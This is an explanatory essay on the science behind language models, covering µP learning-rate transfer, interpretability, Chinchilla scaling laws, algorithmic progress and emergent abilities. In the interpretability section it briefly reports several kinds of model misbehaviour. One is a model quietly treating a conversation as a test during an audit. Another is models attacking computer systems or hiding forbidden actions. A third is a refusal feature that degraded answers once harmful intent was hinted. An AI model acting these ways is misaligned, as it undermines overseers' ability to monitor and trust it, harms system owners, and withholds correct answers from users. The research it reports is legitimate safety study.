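The clearest practical success of theory so far is a method for choosing a learning rate. If the rate is too low, training wastes compute, and if it is too high, the loss may stop falling or shoot up. Developers usually find a good value by trying several, which is practical for a small model but takes too much compute for a very large one. Under the usual set-up, they can't reuse the small model's best rate because the best rate falls as the network gets wider (has more units in each layer), so it would be too high for the large model.

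Greg Yang, Edward Hu and others solved much of this problem with the Maximal Update Parametrization, or µP. The main idea is simple for a unit in the middle of a network of width n:

1. The unit adds up n terms, each of which is a weight multiplied by an input.
2. Before training, the weights are random. Positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so the sum grows only with the square root of n. Starting weights of about 1/√n keep it at a steady size.
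3. A training step changes the weights in a coordinated way. The changes add up instead of cancelling, so their total effect grows with n itself.
4. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η. If the inputs are about 1, a single step therefore changes the sum by about η × n.
5. To keep this change the same at every width, η has to shrink in proportion to 1/n.

Suppose the best learning rate for a network of width 256 is 0.001. Each training step then changes the sum by about 0.26. At width 8,192, the same rate would change it by about 8.2, which could easily make training fail. The new network is 32 times as wide, so the rule divides the rate by 32, to about 0.00003, and the change is about 0.26 again.

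The full theory does this for every part of the network. It writes each rate as

η = η₀ × widthᶜ

where η₀ is the same for all sizes and the exponent c depends on the part (in the example, c is −1). Yang and Hu showed that, as width goes to infinity, every workable choice of exponents leads to one of two results. Either the network's internal features stay frozen, or they go on changing as it learns. µP is the choice that lets them change. A developer can then tune η₀ on a small model and use it for a large one.

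Simon and colleagues show the result for transformers of several widths, trained on a small collection of Wikipedia articles. The best learning rate fell as the models got wider under the usual set-up, but hardly changed under µP.

This meets both requirements for an explanatory advance, though on a small scale. The rule explains why the rate should change, and it predicts the right value for a model that nobody has trained yet. The explanation is incomplete because the theory describes infinitely wide networks, and transfer works only if the best rate stabilizes quickly as real networks get wider. Researchers have found some evidence of why it does, but the theory by itself does not guarantee it. µP also doesn't predict what a model will learn. It helps a developer train a large model without wasting compute, but the developer still has to test the model to see whether it can write a working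 program.

### Whether the valuable abilities can be explained

Cheng thinks the search for a full explanation of language models is hopeless. If someone could write readable rules describing what a model does with every input, those rules would amount to an expert system, a kind of AI from the 1980s in which programmers interviewed specialists and wrote their knowledge as if-then rules. But expert systems are much weaker than language models. Cheng concludes that no such rules exist, and that the abilities that make language models valuable are exactly the ones nobody can explain.

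Cheng illustrates this with Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. Ding's best cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the wear on the blade and the gap between the bones, and the best value of each depends on the others. An apprentice has to learn by practice because no manual could cover every combination. Cheng thinks a language model's skill is of the same kind.

The argument has a gap because it uses "expert systems" to mean first any complete set of readable rules, and then the programs that people managed to write in the 1980s. Those programs were weak because specialists could not put everything they knew into words. Rules that researchers found in some other way, such as by studying a trained network, might not be as weak.

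Cheng also asks more of an explanation than science normally does. Thermodynamics explains the pressure of a gas without following every molecule, and Simon and colleagues remark that a map as detailed as the world would be as big as the world and of little use. µP explains something important about large networks without being a list of if-then rules for their behaviour.

A weaker version of Cheng's claim is probably right, namely that no short account of a language model can guarantee its behaviour in every case. This would follow from a theorem Cheng cites, that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must be wrong for some inputs. Cheng accepts that explanations of particular parts are still useful, and suggests that researchers concentrate on the most dangerous blind spots.

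Cheng gives another example of a method that produced gains without a theory. Claude Shannon described predicting the next letter in 1948, and no theory between then and 2020 led anyone to expect that a model trained to predict text would learn to reason.

### What language models have taught about language

Popescu-Belis complains instead that the development of language models has not substantially deepened anyone's understanding of how human minds process language. He does not deny that the models work, or that they may understand language in their own way.

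His evidence is partly historical. Early researchers tried to build translation programs from linguistic theory, with separate stages for word forms, sentence structure and meaning. The programs were very expensive to develop, and researchers learned little from them about how people translate. From the 1990s, statistical programs that counted sequences of words did better. One team leader reportedly said in the 1980s, "Whenever I fire a linguist our system performance improves." The statistical programs were then replaced by neural networks, which depend even less on theories of language.

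Language models also learn very differently from people. Popescu-Belis estimates that young children hear at most a few thousand words a day. At 5,000 words a day, a child would hear about 18 million words in ten years, whereas developers train large models on trillions of tokens. Children also learn by interacting with other people and physical things. Popescu-Belis finds no strong resemblance between a transformer and a brain, apart from simple units that pass signals through weighted connections.

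Sripada (2026), in *AI and the Retreat of Mysterianism About the Mind*, gives the best reply. The linguist Noam Chomsky long argued that science had made no progress since Descartes in explaining how people choose new and appropriate things to say, and might never make any. The philosopher Jerry Fodor was just as pessimistic about general reasoning. Language models now do both well. Sripada agrees that building a machine is not the same as understanding it, but researchers can look inside a working machine, damage parts of it, retrain it and compare it with other machines, very little of which is possible with a living person.

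The two positions are compatible because Popescu-Belis describes what people have learned so far and Sripada describes what they could now learn. Language models can produce open-ended conversation, so the ability can't be beyond all mechanical explanation, but this doesn't show that people do it in the same way. Sripada thinks people and models probably share some principles, but Simon and colleagues call the extent of any match between artificial and biological networks controversial.

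### Looking inside trained models

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained network by finding the parts that produce its behaviour. In 2025, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its work, still began with the "surprising fact" about language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

Researchers who study how a language model works start with its activations, the numbers that its units produce as it processes a text. For several years, their main tool for reading activations was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites them as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each item, or feature, stands for a single idea. The rewriting loses a lot of information. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that a model with the activations at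 one layer replaced by the autoencoder's version usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute.

A second problem is that a method can produce explanations where there is nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis reported activity related to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for running many statistical tests at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that several popular methods in AI, including sparse autoencoders and some causal analyses, can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks whose parameters are still random. Such networks haven't learned anything, so the explanations must come from the method or from the person interpreting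 the results.

Interpretability is more convincing when researchers use an explanation to predict what changing the model will do. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They traced the drop to a single feature connected with refusal, which stopped parts of the network from attending to the correct answer. Suppressing that feature brought accuracy back up to 93%.

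This is understanding in Freeborn's sense, because the team's model of the mechanism predicted the effect of a change. But it covers one behaviour in one fairly small model, and the team describes the work as preliminary. Freeborn says that neural networks have a "fractured" understanding of the world, made of pieces that work locally and don't fit into a few general principles, and the same could be said of what people know about neural networks.

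Newer tools describe a model's internal state in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in English and another to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have carried much of the information. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool detected cases where the model treated a conversation as a test without saying so. A description can still mislead a human reader because the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truth, so the researchers checked the findings with other methods. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version of a related tool, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway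 through its calculation.

Some researchers think the field gave up too early on a simpler approach, studying individual neurons, the units a network already has. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that neurons are much easier to understand than most people believe. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could explain only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. With better tools and a newer model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% have one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative outputs are counted separately. Many jobs that seem unrelated have a common origin. For example, one neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

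Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the 90% depends on how strictly one defines a single job. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study also from Goodfire, supports him. It finds that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when those neurons will be active. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that the head of OpenAI took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership. Even if Cammarata is right and researchers could describe every neuron, they would still have to work out how millions of neurons combine to write a proof or deceive a user.

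The largest laboratories have become less ambitious about fully explaining language models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had moved from reverse-engineering networks to solving specific safety problems and measuring the results. Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. It had long aimed to understand fully how neural networks work, but now gives priority to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Explaining networks completely has proved difficult, but translating their activations into text has gone better. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that do this, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

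The change is only weak evidence that a full explanation is impossible, because Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can learn less from reading it. Some models have attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to find out why. A team facing these problems would have good reason to postpone a long-term project even if it expected the project to succeed.

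## Scaling laws, and how much progress came from new ideas

Developers use scaling laws to predict a new language model's loss quite accurately before they train it, though nobody can list in advance everything the model will be able to do. People who call language models "just engineering" often have these laws in mind. If a company can calculate how much better a bigger model will be, building it looks like a matter of money.

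### What the formula predicts

In 2022 a team at DeepMind led by Jordan Hoffmann trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a formula to their losses. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after a model that the team built to test it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the model's loss.
- N is the number of parameters.
- D is the number of tokens in the training text.
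- E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. After "My sister's name is", for example, many names are possible.
- A and α set how much loss the model's limited size adds, and how quickly that part shrinks as the model grows.
- B and β do the same for the limited amount of text.

With the constants that the team published, the law is

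L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size term is therefore 0.083 and its text term is 0.163, so its predicted loss is about 1.94.

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP in this case. A developer could have used the same compute to train a model four times as large on a quarter as much text. The size term would then fall to 0.052, but the text term would rise to 0.241, for a loss of 1.98. The difference in loss is small, but a model with a better balance of size and text could have reached 1.98 with less than a third of the compute.

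The exponents also show how quickly returns diminish. Halving the size term takes 7.7 times as many parameters, and halving the text term takes 11.9 times as much text. Doing both takes about 91 times as much compute and lowers Chinchilla's loss from 1.94 to 1.81, and no amount of compute can lower it below 1.69.

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had concluded from an earlier scaling law that a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model about 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much text. Under Hoffmann's constants, the developer should make the model about 2.8 times as large and use about 3.5 times as much text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites later studies that traced Kaplan's error to small models, an incomplete count of parameters and a training setting that should have varied with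 size.

Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed Hoffmann's data in 2024 and revised E from 1.69 to 1.8. Estimates from other collections of web text range from 1.68 to 2.01. The choice of E changes how much improvement appears to be left. For a model with a loss of 1.94, the gap above E is 0.25 with the original value and 0.14 with the corrected one.

The law predicts only loss on text like the training text. Researchers can't tell from a loss of 1.94 whether a model can write a working program, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly. The law also doesn't cover training after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning.

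### Whether a fitted law can support a prediction

Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws with those of Kepler and Ohm, which scientists found in their measurements and explained only later. Kepler's third law, published in 1619, relates the length of a planet's year P, in Earth years, to its average distance from the Sun a, in multiples of the Earth's distance:

P² = a³

Mars is 1.52 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year should last about 1.87 Earth years, and it actually lasts 1.88. Kepler had no correct explanation for this relationship. Newton explained it with gravity in 1687.

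The physicist David Deutsch thinks that a trend without an explanation supports no prediction at all. In his 2009 talk *A new way to explain explanation*, he argues that good explanations are hard to vary, because every detail is needed to explain the facts. The ancient Greeks attributed winter to the sadness of the goddess Demeter, whose daughter had to return to the underworld every year. This was a bad explanation, even though observation could have refuted it, because a different story about the gods would have explained winter equally well. The modern explanation, the tilt of the Earth's axis, is hard to vary, and the same tilt also accounts for the height of the Sun in the sky and the opposite seasons in the two hemispheres. Deutsch says "you're being told a wizard did it" when someone claims that a statistical trend will continue but gives no hard-to-vary account of its cause.

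He kept to this view in *Against Bayesianism*, a later interview with the podcaster Joe Walker, where he agreed that good explanations separate legitimate prediction from prophecy. He admires a passage in Jules Verne whose characters argue that there must be land near the South Pole because they have seen many icebergs in the southern seas, and icebergs come from glaciers, which form on land. They don't base their conclusion on explorers having found continents everywhere else.

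Deutsch's objection is too strong if taken literally. Kepler's laws supported excellent predictions for decades before Newton. Kepler calculated that Mercury would cross the face of the Sun on 7 November 1631, and the astronomer Pierre Gassendi watched it happen. Scaling laws have had similar successes, such as predicting GPT-3's loss.

But Deutsch is right that a fitted law doesn't show where it will fail. Ohm's law makes the current through a wire proportional to the voltage. Someone who measured a light bulb's filament at very low voltages and extrapolated to mains voltage would predict roughly ten times the actual current, because the filament's resistance rises as it heats up. A physicist who knows why metals resist current would expect this. Kaplan's advice on model size failed in much the same way. It fitted the small models well, but developers who followed it with large ones wasted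 compute.

The objection is also stronger against the many forecasts of AI progress that extend a trend over time, such as the yearly improvement in the best models. The Chinchilla law predicts how much loss will fall if N and D increase by given amounts. A yearly trend continues only if companies keep finding chips, electricity, text and new methods, and a scaling law doesn't predict whether they will. Someone who expects the trend to continue after one of these runs short needs a separate reason to think something else will replace it.

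A scaling law predicts the loss of models that nobody has trained yet but doesn't explain that loss, so it meets half of the definition of an explanatory advance.

### Proposed explanations of the exponents

A full explanation would show why loss falls as a power law in model size and data, and why the exponents are around 0.3 instead of, say, 1. Simon and colleagues list several candidate explanations, most of which attribute the law to structure in the data.

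One explanation for scaling laws is geometric. Suppose a model handles a new text by relating it to similar texts from its training, so that its error depends on how far away the nearest ones are. If texts varied along a single line, halving the distance between neighbours would take twice as many texts. On a flat surface it would take four times as many, and in ten dimensions 1,024 times as many. Error would therefore fall as a power of the amount of data, with a smaller exponent when the data had more dimensions.

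Another possible explanation is that some knowledge, like basic grammar, helps with nearly every sentence, while other knowledge, like the rules of cricket, helps with very few. If a model learns the most useful things first, and usefulness declines as a power law from one thing to the next, the loss from what it hasn't yet learned will also follow a power law. A third possibility is that networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere with each other. This interference shrinks as the network gets wider.

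All of these accounts produce a power law, so the observed curve can't show which is right. By Deutsch's standard this is a bad sign, because any of them could replace another and still fit the facts. A better test would be to calculate the exponent from measurements of the data before training the models. According to Simon and colleagues, nobody can yet do this reliably for realistic networks and data, although work from 2026 has made some progress. They add that the exponents may depend on the network's design and training method as well as the data. If so, a new design could increase what developers gain from each further increase in compute, rather than only giving every model the same boost.

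### Measuring ideas in units of compute

Researchers compare new ideas with extra compute by measuring how much compute each idea saves. A method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If an old method needs 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 2 × 10¹⁹, the gain is 5.

Anson Ho and colleagues published the best-known estimate in 2024. They fitted a statistical model to results from hundreds of language models, with performance depending on parameters, data and date. They attributed the effect of the date to better methods, which they estimated gave a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. Training compute grew roughly 10-million-fold over a similar period. Because the two gains multiply, it is natural to compare them on a log scale, where better methods made up nearly two-fifths of the total.

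Ho has since joined the critics of this estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he points out that his statistical model assumed every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could badly bias the result in either direction, and that the true rate of growth might be as much as nine times slower. Across the studies Ho reviews, the error bars range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

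Estimates that agree do not always support each other, either. Three well-known figures imply that the compute needed for a given result halves every 8, 6 and 7.5 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this agreement is a coincidence, because two of the figures concern training and the third concerns running a finished model.

All of these studies infer progress from models that companies happened to build. Only an experiment can show what would have happened if someone had trained an old design with modern amounts of compute.

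### What happens when researchers remove the improvements

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They began with ablations, replacing one component of a modern network at a time with its older equivalent, retraining the network and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. They tested the non-linear function in each unit, the way the network represents word order, the steps that keep its numbers at a steady size, the learning rate schedule, and the optimizer, which adjusts the parameters.

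Most of these changes gave less than a twofold gain, and their effects overlapped. If the gains were independent, all the changes together, including the switch from the recurrent LSTM to the transformer, should have given a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Adding other studies' estimates for better data, better tokenizers and one further design change brought the total to only about 76-fold, roughly 290 times too small to account for the overall gain.

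The networks were tiny, however. The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, so GPT-3 was about 6,000 times as large as the biggest of them. An improvement that makes little difference at this size could make a large one in a bigger model. To check, the researchers trained LSTMs and transformers over a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each. With C for training compute in FLOP, the results for the LSTM and an early transformer were

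LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7/C^0.067

early transformer: L = 1.9 + 74.9/C^0.089

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute because their scaling exponents differ. Each time compute increases tenfold, the part of the loss above 1.9 falls by about 14% for the LSTM and 19% for the transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

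The researchers then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023. The calculation for the early transformer goes as follows:

1. At this level of compute, the transformer's loss is 1.9 + 0.806, or about 2.71.
2. For the LSTM to match it, 39.7/C^0.067 has to equal 0.806, which requires about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
3. Dividing this by 1.3 × 10²² gives a gain of about 1,400.

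With unrounded exponents, the paper's figure is 1,309. This is the product of a 352-fold gain from replacing the LSTM with a transformer that follows Kaplan's advice on proportions and a 3.7-fold gain from switching to Chinchilla's proportions. All the other changes together multiply this by about 2.6, bringing the total to 3,360.

Because the gains multiply, their shares only make sense on a log scale. The logarithms to base 10 of 352 and 3.7 are 2.55 and 0.57, and the logarithm of 3,360 is 3.53:

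(2.55 + 0.57) / 3.53 = 0.88

Two changes account for 88% of the gain, and the transformer alone for 72%. The total gain is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho's estimate. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many small improvements they didn't test, or an error in the exponents could explain the difference.

The switch to Chinchilla's proportions was an unusual idea because it came from better measurement rather than a new mechanism. Its value grows with scale. By the paper's formula, it barely reduces the compute needed at 10²⁰ FLOP, but cuts it by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and by a factor of about 18 at 10²⁴. These estimates hold only if developers had been following Kaplan's advice exactly, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they were.

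### How far to trust the extrapolation

The total depends on extrapolating the curves far beyond the experiments. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure lies about five powers of ten beyond them. The final experiments took only three days on eight graphics processors. If the true gap between the two exponents is 25% larger or smaller than measured, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves match the experiments at 10¹⁶ FLOP.

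The LSTM's curve is less reliable than the transformer's. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers, but very little time on large LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that better training settings might narrow the gap. Their transformer exponent is close to the one found in a comparable study, but they had little to compare the LSTM exponent with.

The 88% figure is more reliable than the 3,360 figure, because the two changes that depend on scale still made up most of the gain in every variation the researchers tried. Other work also supports the conclusion that the transformer contributed far more than the changes that followed it. Ho's 2024 study put the transformer's gain at 60-fold, and Gundlach's curves imply a gain of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels.

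Mixture-of-experts, one of the smaller changes, may have contributed more than estimated. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks and uses only a few of them for each token, which saves compute. Gundlach and colleagues assume a twofold gain at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies with larger figures, 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰. The studies differ on the size of the gain, but in both it grows with compute. The transformer may therefore account for less than 72%, while the share that depends on scale would be even higher.

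When a gain grows with compute, the yearly rate of progress also depends on which older model you compare against. Suppose developers add mixture-of-experts to the transformer, invent nothing else, and use more compute every year. On Gundlach's assumptions, their models would appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency over an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows. But they would stay twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so the rate of progress measured against it would be zero. A chart could therefore show steady exponential progress in algorithms even if developers were only using more compute on an existing design.

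Using somewhat different figures from the same research, Forethought estimates that progress up to 2025 amounted to a 21,400-fold gain with the actual growth in compute, but would have been only a 155-fold gain if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the transformer.

### Better data

The experiments on network design do not test changes in the training text. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but they now filter and rewrite the pages and add text that other models have produced for particular tasks.

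Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this directly. They took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, instead of on loss, because some collections are inherently harder to predict than others. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer text gave a 12-fold gain and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain.

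The separate gains would multiply to about 44-fold. But when Patel and Han changed the text and the recipe together, the gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. As with Gundlach's ablations, combining improvements measured separately overstates the total.

All of the recipes were for transformers, so the 3.7-fold gain leaves out the largest change that Gundlach and colleagues found. The two studies are therefore consistent. In both, about six years of changes to the transformer's design saved only a modest amount of compute in small models.

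The result for data may not hold in large models. Poor text wastes much of a small model's limited capacity, while a large model can absorb much more of it. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and a developer who runs out has to train on the same text repeatedly. Forethought cites research in which filtering helped at low compute but hurt at high compute. Patel and Han raise this problem themselves. They think work on model design was valuable mainly because it made very large training runs possible, a benefit that compute-equivalent gains measured in small models don't include. Without that work, such runs tend to become unstable, run out of memory or take too long.

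Some of the apparent gain from data also comes from compute used to train other models. In distillation, developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT with about 3% of the training compute. But the 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on.

### Ideas or compute

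Measurements of progress in language models don't cleanly separate the contribution of new ideas from that of compute. One idea, the transformer, accounts for most of the gains from better methods, but its full benefit requires a lot of compute. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods brought a total gain of about 20-fold over the decade, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to hardware. At larger scales, the gain depends on the transformer and compute together, so it can't be divided into a separate share for each.

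The best-known argument for crediting progress to compute is computer scientist Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton argued that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that could use more computation had repeatedly beaten methods that relied on human knowledge of the subject. The lesson was bitter because it made so much careful work by experts look wasted. In chess, one of his examples, many researchers tried to give computers a human understanding of the game, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching an enormous number of positions.

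GPT-3 seemed to confirm this a year later. Its designers had not built in any grammar or rules of reasoning. Shortly after its release, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published a small version of the GPT design in about 300 lines of code and wrote that GPT "is not a complicated model". If so little code is enough to implement the design, most of the difference between his version and GPT-3 has to come from compute and data.

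However, the LSTM is a general method too. It learns from text, has no built-in grammar and improves with compute. A researcher who had taken Sutton's advice in 2016 could have scaled up LSTMs, but if Gundlach's curves are right, they would have needed over a thousand times as much compute to match an early transformer at 2023 levels of compute. In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton recommends methods that make good use of compute, but doesn't explain how to find them. Karpathy's code is only 300 lines long partly because other people had spent years working out what to put in it.

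Sutton's defenders can reply that the transformer was a step in the direction he recommended, because it removed the LSTM's fixed-size memory and made better use of parallel chips. This is fair, but much easier to argue in hindsight. Gundlach and colleagues note that changes of this kind can look modest in small experiments, and that some might make small models worse. A laboratory may therefore need a great deal of compute to recognise a good idea. This supports Sutton on the importance of compute, but it also implies that more compute will not produce another advance like the transformer unless someone has the idea for it.

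Whether language models are a feat of engineering and not a fundamental advance, as the sceptic's first premise holds, depends on the period as well as on the meaning of "fundamental advance". The transformer was a major enabling method. The design changes between 2018 and 2023 fit the sceptic's description much better, since they were mostly small and overlapping. The opposite argument is that companies will reach general AI through compute, data and steady refinement. These results support it less than its proponents might expect, because refining the design contributed little. Gundlach's results suggest that if compute and text run short, large gains would have to come from another rare change on the scale of the transformer.

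### Reinforcement learning and reasoning

Both experiments cover pretraining only, and Patel and Han say that many of the gains of the last two years have come from reinforcement learning. Estimates for this stage are much rougher. According to Epoch AI, Ho and a colleague calculated in 2025 that the first reasoning models did as well on difficult science and mathematics questions as if they had been trained with about ten times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues add that these models also cost substantially more to run, because they write out long reasoning before they answer. Anthropic has given an informal figure of threefold a year for all improvements after pretraining, without explaining where it came from.

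Ho's own best guess for pretraining and later stages together is a tenfold gain in efficiency each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. Over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, that rate would make the later model about a million times as efficient, which he finds hard to believe because their designs are fairly similar. He thinks that better data and methods whose gains grow with compute explain part of the improvement, but he isn't sure that they account for all of it.

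Forethought wrote in August 2026 that nobody has a clean formula for how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute, like the one Gundlach and colleagues have for pretraining. Such a formula is hard to produce partly because reinforcement learning comes last, after many other choices about data and training, so it is difficult to vary on its own. Its greatest benefit may also be on tasks unlike those in training, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that benefit.

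Still, there is good reason to expect the gain to depend on scale. In DeepSeek's method, a model learns nothing about how to solve a problem if all 16 of its attempts fail, because there is no successful attempt to reinforce. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts, but at a success rate of 0.01% the chance is about 0.2%. Small or poorly pretrained models often succeed that rarely, and Forethought cites several studies in which they stopped improving much earlier than larger ones.

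So reasoning models may follow the same pattern as the transformer. The basic idea of rewarding correct answers is decades old, and it would have achieved very little with GPT-2. Millidge similarly counts reinforcement learning on language models as a real breakthrough in algorithms but also in data, because pretraining had made the models good enough to find some right answers by chance. An estimate that attributes the whole gain to reinforcement learning therefore leaves out the pretraining that made it work.

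## Emergent abilities and what they show

A language model's loss falls smoothly as the model gets larger, but its skill at a particular task may stay near zero across a wide range of sizes and then rise quickly. In three-digit addition, the standard example, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters gave the right sum less than 1% of the time. The model with 13 billion parameters was right 8% of the time, and the one with 175 billion was right 80% of the time. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) points out that both patterns can hold at once, just as the average weather for a season is easier to predict than the weather on a given day.

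Researchers call an ability emergent when it appears suddenly as models get larger. Some people conclude that scale alone produces new kinds of ability, so general AI may need no new ideas. Others answer that the sudden rise comes from how researchers score the models, or that being surprised by a model only shows how little anyone understands it.

### What counts as emergent

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definition, which is that an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays close to random guessing up to some scale and then rises well above chance, so nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from smaller models. The idea goes back to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay in which the physicist Philip Anderson argued that large systems have properties their parts lack.

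The scale at which an ability appears varies between models. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA, with 137 billion, did little better than chance. Google's later model PaLM beat chance on all of them with only 62 billion parameters, perhaps because of better training data or design changes. An ability missing from today's small models may therefore appear in future models of the same size.

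Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, replaced size with loss. On their definition, an ability is emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. They trained more than 30 models on the same collection of text and tested them on 12 sets of tasks. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which consisted of exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss L had fallen to about 2.2:

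score above chance = f(L) if L < 2.2, and 0 otherwise

Here f(L) grows gradually as the loss falls, so Du and colleagues found a sharp starting point for these abilities but not a sudden jump from failure to success.

The figure of 2.2 applies only to their text and tokenizer. Even on the same test text, models with equal loss can differ in ability. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes an experiment in which Elhady and others continued training a mainly English model on Basque. They trained one version only on Basque and the other on Basque with some English. Both ended with almost the same loss on Basque text, but only the second suddenly improved on multiple-choice tests, by eight percentage points.

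Other researchers call an ability emergent if nobody explicitly trained the model for it, and have applied the word to analogies and legal reasoning, for example. This definition is hard to apply because pretraining covers so much. OpenAI did not set out to teach GPT-3 addition, but the web text it trained on contains many sums. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) cites another definition with almost the opposite emphasis, in which an emergent property is one that the model learned from its pretraining data. If emergence means a lack of explicit training, an ability that improves slowly can be emergent, but one that developers deliberately teach with reinforcement learning cannot, even if it appears suddenly.

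Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, set a much stricter standard. They argue that in physics, emergence means that a system has reorganised so that a shorter description is enough to predict it. For example, an engineer can calculate how water flows through a pipe from its pressure and density without tracking individual molecules. For a language model, the equivalent would be a new, compressed internal representation that the model uses to perform the task. A jump in accuracy is not enough, because a program can also go from failing every test to passing when a programmer adds a missing final loop, and that isn't emergence.

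Krakauer and colleagues' best candidate is OthelloGPT, a small transformer that researchers trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board, which nobody had shown it. Wei's definition would not cover this case because it involved no increase in scale. Krakauer and colleagues are still cautious about it, because another study concluded that the representation was really a large collection of separate rules of thumb.

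McKenzie's *Emergence* (2025), a review covering fields from physics to sociology, supports Krakauer's team on one point. McKenzie defines an emergent property as one that the parts of a system lack, and says nobody has established that suddenness or unpredictability is necessary or sufficient for emergence. Havlík also considers definitions based on the shape of a curve superficial, but he concludes that language models' abilities are emergent because nobody can derive them from the behaviour of single units. He and Krakauer's team agree on most of the facts, but he treats the lack of a simpler description as a sign of emergence, while they treat it as a reason not to use the word.

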